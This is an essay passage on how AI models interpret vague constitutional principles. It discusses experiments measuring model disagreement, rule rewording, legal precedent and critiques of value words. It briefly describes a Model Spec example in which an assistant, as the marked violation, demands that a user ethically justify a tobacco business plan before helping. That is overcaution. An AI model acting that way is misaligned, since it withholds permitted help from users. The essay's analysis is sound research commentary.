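The first panel was five openly available models. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, at least one dissented in over 85%. Under one of these, an answer had to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and under the other, it had to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

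Much of this disagreement probably has little to do with what moral words mean. Most people ask chatbots for help with an essay or some code, and it is hard to say whether a good answer about a spreadsheet "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. The models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied at all. He and colleagues observe that constitutional AI never checks whether a rule applies.

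The models also interpreted rules differently. The researchers selected conversations in which a narrow reading of a rule gave one verdict and a broad reading gave the other, then checked which verdict each model reached without guidance. All five leaned towards broad readings on average. They leaned very strongly that way for a rule about minimizing existential risks, but most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity narrowly. When developers leave a word undefined, how it is read therefore depends partly on which model they use and on the rest of the sentence.

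### Rewriting rules and constraining interpreters

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both modelled on American law. The first resembles an agency replacing a loose statute with clearer regulations. They took the five rules that caused the most disagreement among twelve interpreters, each the same model told to follow a different method of interpretation. They gave a smaller model a few contentious conversations, had it generate ten new wordings at a time, and kept whichever produced the least disagreement. In another version, they trained the smaller model with a reward for reducing disagreement and a penalty for straying far from the original text.

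Average disagreement over the 5,000 test conversations fell by between 72% and 95%:

| What the original rule required | What the revision requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
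| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The fourth rule's original score is about what one would get if one interpreter in twelve disagreed with the others about every conversation. After the revision, the score is what one would get if a single interpreter disagreed in about one conversation in twelve and everyone agreed in the rest.

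The second remedy keeps the rule's wording and tells the interpreters how to read it, as courts do with their canons of construction. The researchers gave the same panel of five models a shared instruction, such as to read the rule narrowly or to read it broadly in light of its purpose. They tested twelve instructions on the five rules that had most divided the panel. On every rule, disagreement was highest, or nearly the highest, when the models received no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

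Restricting the permitted methods of interpretation can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can't because it leaves fewer readings to choose from. Suppose twelve methods split ten to two, which gives a disagreement of 0.65. If the developer permits only four of them, including both dissenters, the split becomes two to two and disagreement rises to 1. A developer can be sure of reducing disagreement only by testing the methods and choosing ones that agree with each other.

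### Whether agreement means better judgment

The revised rules in the table still do not define "cruelty" or "privacy". The first three mainly replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. An answer about spreadsheets neither opposes slavery nor condones it, so it arguably breaks the original rule and plainly satisfies the new one. The experiment is good evidence that drafting affects agreement, but it provides little evidence about whether exact definitions of moral words would help, because nobody tested any.

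The revision also changes what the rule requires. If a student asks for the economic case that Roman landowners made for slavery, an answer that sets it out without comment may satisfy the new rule, but it hardly "opposes" slavery. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change of meaning. Perhaps they were thinking of ordinary conversations, where the two rules lead to the same behaviour.

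Low disagreement is a proxy for good interpretation, so a search that minimizes disagreement can favor wordings that are easy to agree on but interpret the original rule badly. For example, "Your response must contain at least one word" would produce almost no disagreement. The penalty for large edits is only a crude safeguard, because a small edit can reverse a rule. The same model judged the wordings during the search and in the final test, so they may suit that model better than others.

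He et al. accept that consistent verdicts need not match what the author of a rule intended, and that reasonable people sometimes value ambiguity. For example, if everyone who interprets a hospital's rule on harm ignores humiliation, they all agree but are all wrong. Disagreement can also be useful as a warning. Liu et al. improved training by discarding the answers on which two judges disagreed most. A developer who rewords the rule to remove disagreement loses that warning.

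Consistency is still worth having. Two patients who describe the same symptoms should get the same help, and users can't learn what to expect from a model whose reading of "harm" changes from day to day. Consistent mistakes are also easier to correct, because people can point to them and expect them to recur. Agreement is therefore better as a minimum requirement than as a goal to maximize.

Later tests have used more capable models and full guiding documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve leading models diverged significantly on over 70,000 of them. When the researchers checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's Spec, frequent violations were 5 to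 13 times as common on requests that had divided the twelve models as on others. Three strong models acting as judges agreed only moderately about whether an answer complied. Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find passages that are unclear or contain conflicting principles.

With its March essay, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The company uses it partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as intended. Newer models comply more often, although the comparison slightly favors them because it tests older models against rules written after their release.

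### Letting decided cases fill in a word

Courts seldom define a word like "cruel" once and for all. They decide cases, give reasons, and treat later cases the same way unless there is a relevant difference. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI developers both have to make general language govern decisions nobody can foresee, and that developers can learn from how judges do it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider programme in which AI systems would comply with the content of law, borrow its methods of interpretation, and use legal structures as models for building trust and cooperation.

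Cases can narrow the meaning of a word. Suppose a developer gives a model the principle "Do not help a user to be cruel to someone", and a review panel decides three requests. The panel allows a man's request for birthday jokes about a friend who has asked his guests to make fun of him. It forbids a woman's request for a message telling her former partner everything his friends secretly dislike about him, because the message has no purpose except to hurt. It allows a manager's request for help telling an employee plainly that he will lose his job unless his work improves, because the employee needs to know.

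There are many exact readings of "cruel" that the panel could have started with. The table shows what three of them imply.

| Request | Panel's decision | Cruel if it hurts | Cruel if the user means to hurt | Cruel if it hurts more than a decent purpose needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday jokes | Allow | Cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| Message to former partner | Forbid | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
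| Warning to employee | Allow | Cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| Jokes about a stammer | Undecided | Cruel | Not cruel | Cruel |

The first three decisions rule out the reading on which anything hurtful is cruel, but they fit both of the others. In the fourth case, a user asks for affectionate jokes about a colleague's stammer to read out at the colleague's leaving party. The user means no harm, and the colleague doesn't know about the request. If the panel forbids these jokes and suggests others, it also rules out the reading that depends on the user's intentions. This narrows what "cruel" could mean, though nobody has defined it. The remaining reading still leaves the panel to decide what a "decent purpose" is, and a fifth case may show that this reading is wrong too.

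There is some evidence that this works. *Case Law Grounding*, a paper by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that He and colleagues cite, compared decisions based on a community's past cases with decisions based on written guidelines. For four of the five groups studied, the decisions based on cases matched the group's own judgments more closely, whether people or language models made them. Past cases may simply contain more information than a page of guidelines, but that is part of their appeal, because a community can supply decisions that it could never have summed up in a rule.

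The Model Spec uses something like precedents, which are short examples with a compliant answer and a violation. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant supplies the plan in the compliant answer, but in the violation it begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI says that good examples bring out difficult conflicts and take a clear position on them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October do not, because several considerations all favour the same answer. The cruel message was likewise a far less useful case than the stammer, because all three readings agreed on it and so the decision did not narrow the word.

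Precedent has its own weaknesses. Any two cases differ, so a model biased toward a certain result can usually find a distinction to justify it. Courts limit this through appeals, published reasons and opposing lawyers, but AI training has nothing comparable, as He and colleagues point out. If a model's own past answers counted as precedents, unreviewed early mistakes would bind its later decisions. A small public collection of cases decided by people is safer, provided they can overrule bad decisions. Users also can't predict a model's decisions as exactly from cases as from a rule, because they have to reason from the cases just as the model does.

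Anthropic's constitution draws on a different part of legal method. Where the text needs interpretation, Claude is meant to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording, its stated reasons and its authors' views on particular cases. This is close to how Dworkin thought judges should read law. It also partly addresses a complaint by He and colleagues that AI constitutions lack the record of debate that helps courts interpret statutes. Their experiment used sentences from 2023 without accompanying reasons, so it can't show how much such reasons help.

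### Objections to relying on value words

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes what it calls "values-as-text", the practice of stating values to an AI system in unstructured language. A bare word like "fairness" has no structure to limit how a system interprets it, and the text doesn't distinguish a value that someone lives by from a slogan or a passing preference. The paper proposes richer models of value, which would represent what people care about in enough detail for a system to reason about it and for others to check the reasoning.

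This is a fair criticism of the principles that He and colleagues tested. It applies less well to the documents of 2026, which supplement value words with reasons, factors to consider, examples and an order of priority. These constrain interpretation only loosely, but a patient or a legislator can read and dispute them. A formal model of fairness might constrain a system more tightly, but somebody would still have to decide what goes into it. If the model gave each consideration a fixed weight, it could go wrong as the medical rubrics did, where a weighted sum rewarded long answers that left out the most important advice. The criticism does show that a developer who writes only "be fair" has left most of the work of defining fairness for later.

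*Metis AI* claims that whole tasks with "normative open texture" resist automation. Existing norms do not settle what counts as doing these tasks well, and someone has to work that out along the way. For example, a head teacher may have to decide how a school should respond after one pupil humiliates another online. She can't look up the right answer, and the past answers used to train a system may not include a relevantly similar case.

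Open texture alone can't prevent automation. A word has open texture if even one possible case would be left open, and software recognizes cats well even though it would fail on Waismann's gigantic cat. Whether a word's use can be automated depends on how often open cases arise and how much is at stake in them. People have no rule for these cases either. They reason from similar ones, as judges do, and a capable model can do that too.

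The head teacher's task is hard to automate for another reason, which would remain even if "fair" had an exact definition. The parents of both pupils want someone who can hear them, take responsibility for the decision and change it if it turns out badly. A model might suggest a fairer response than hers, and she would be wise to read it, but the school has not given the model authority to decide.
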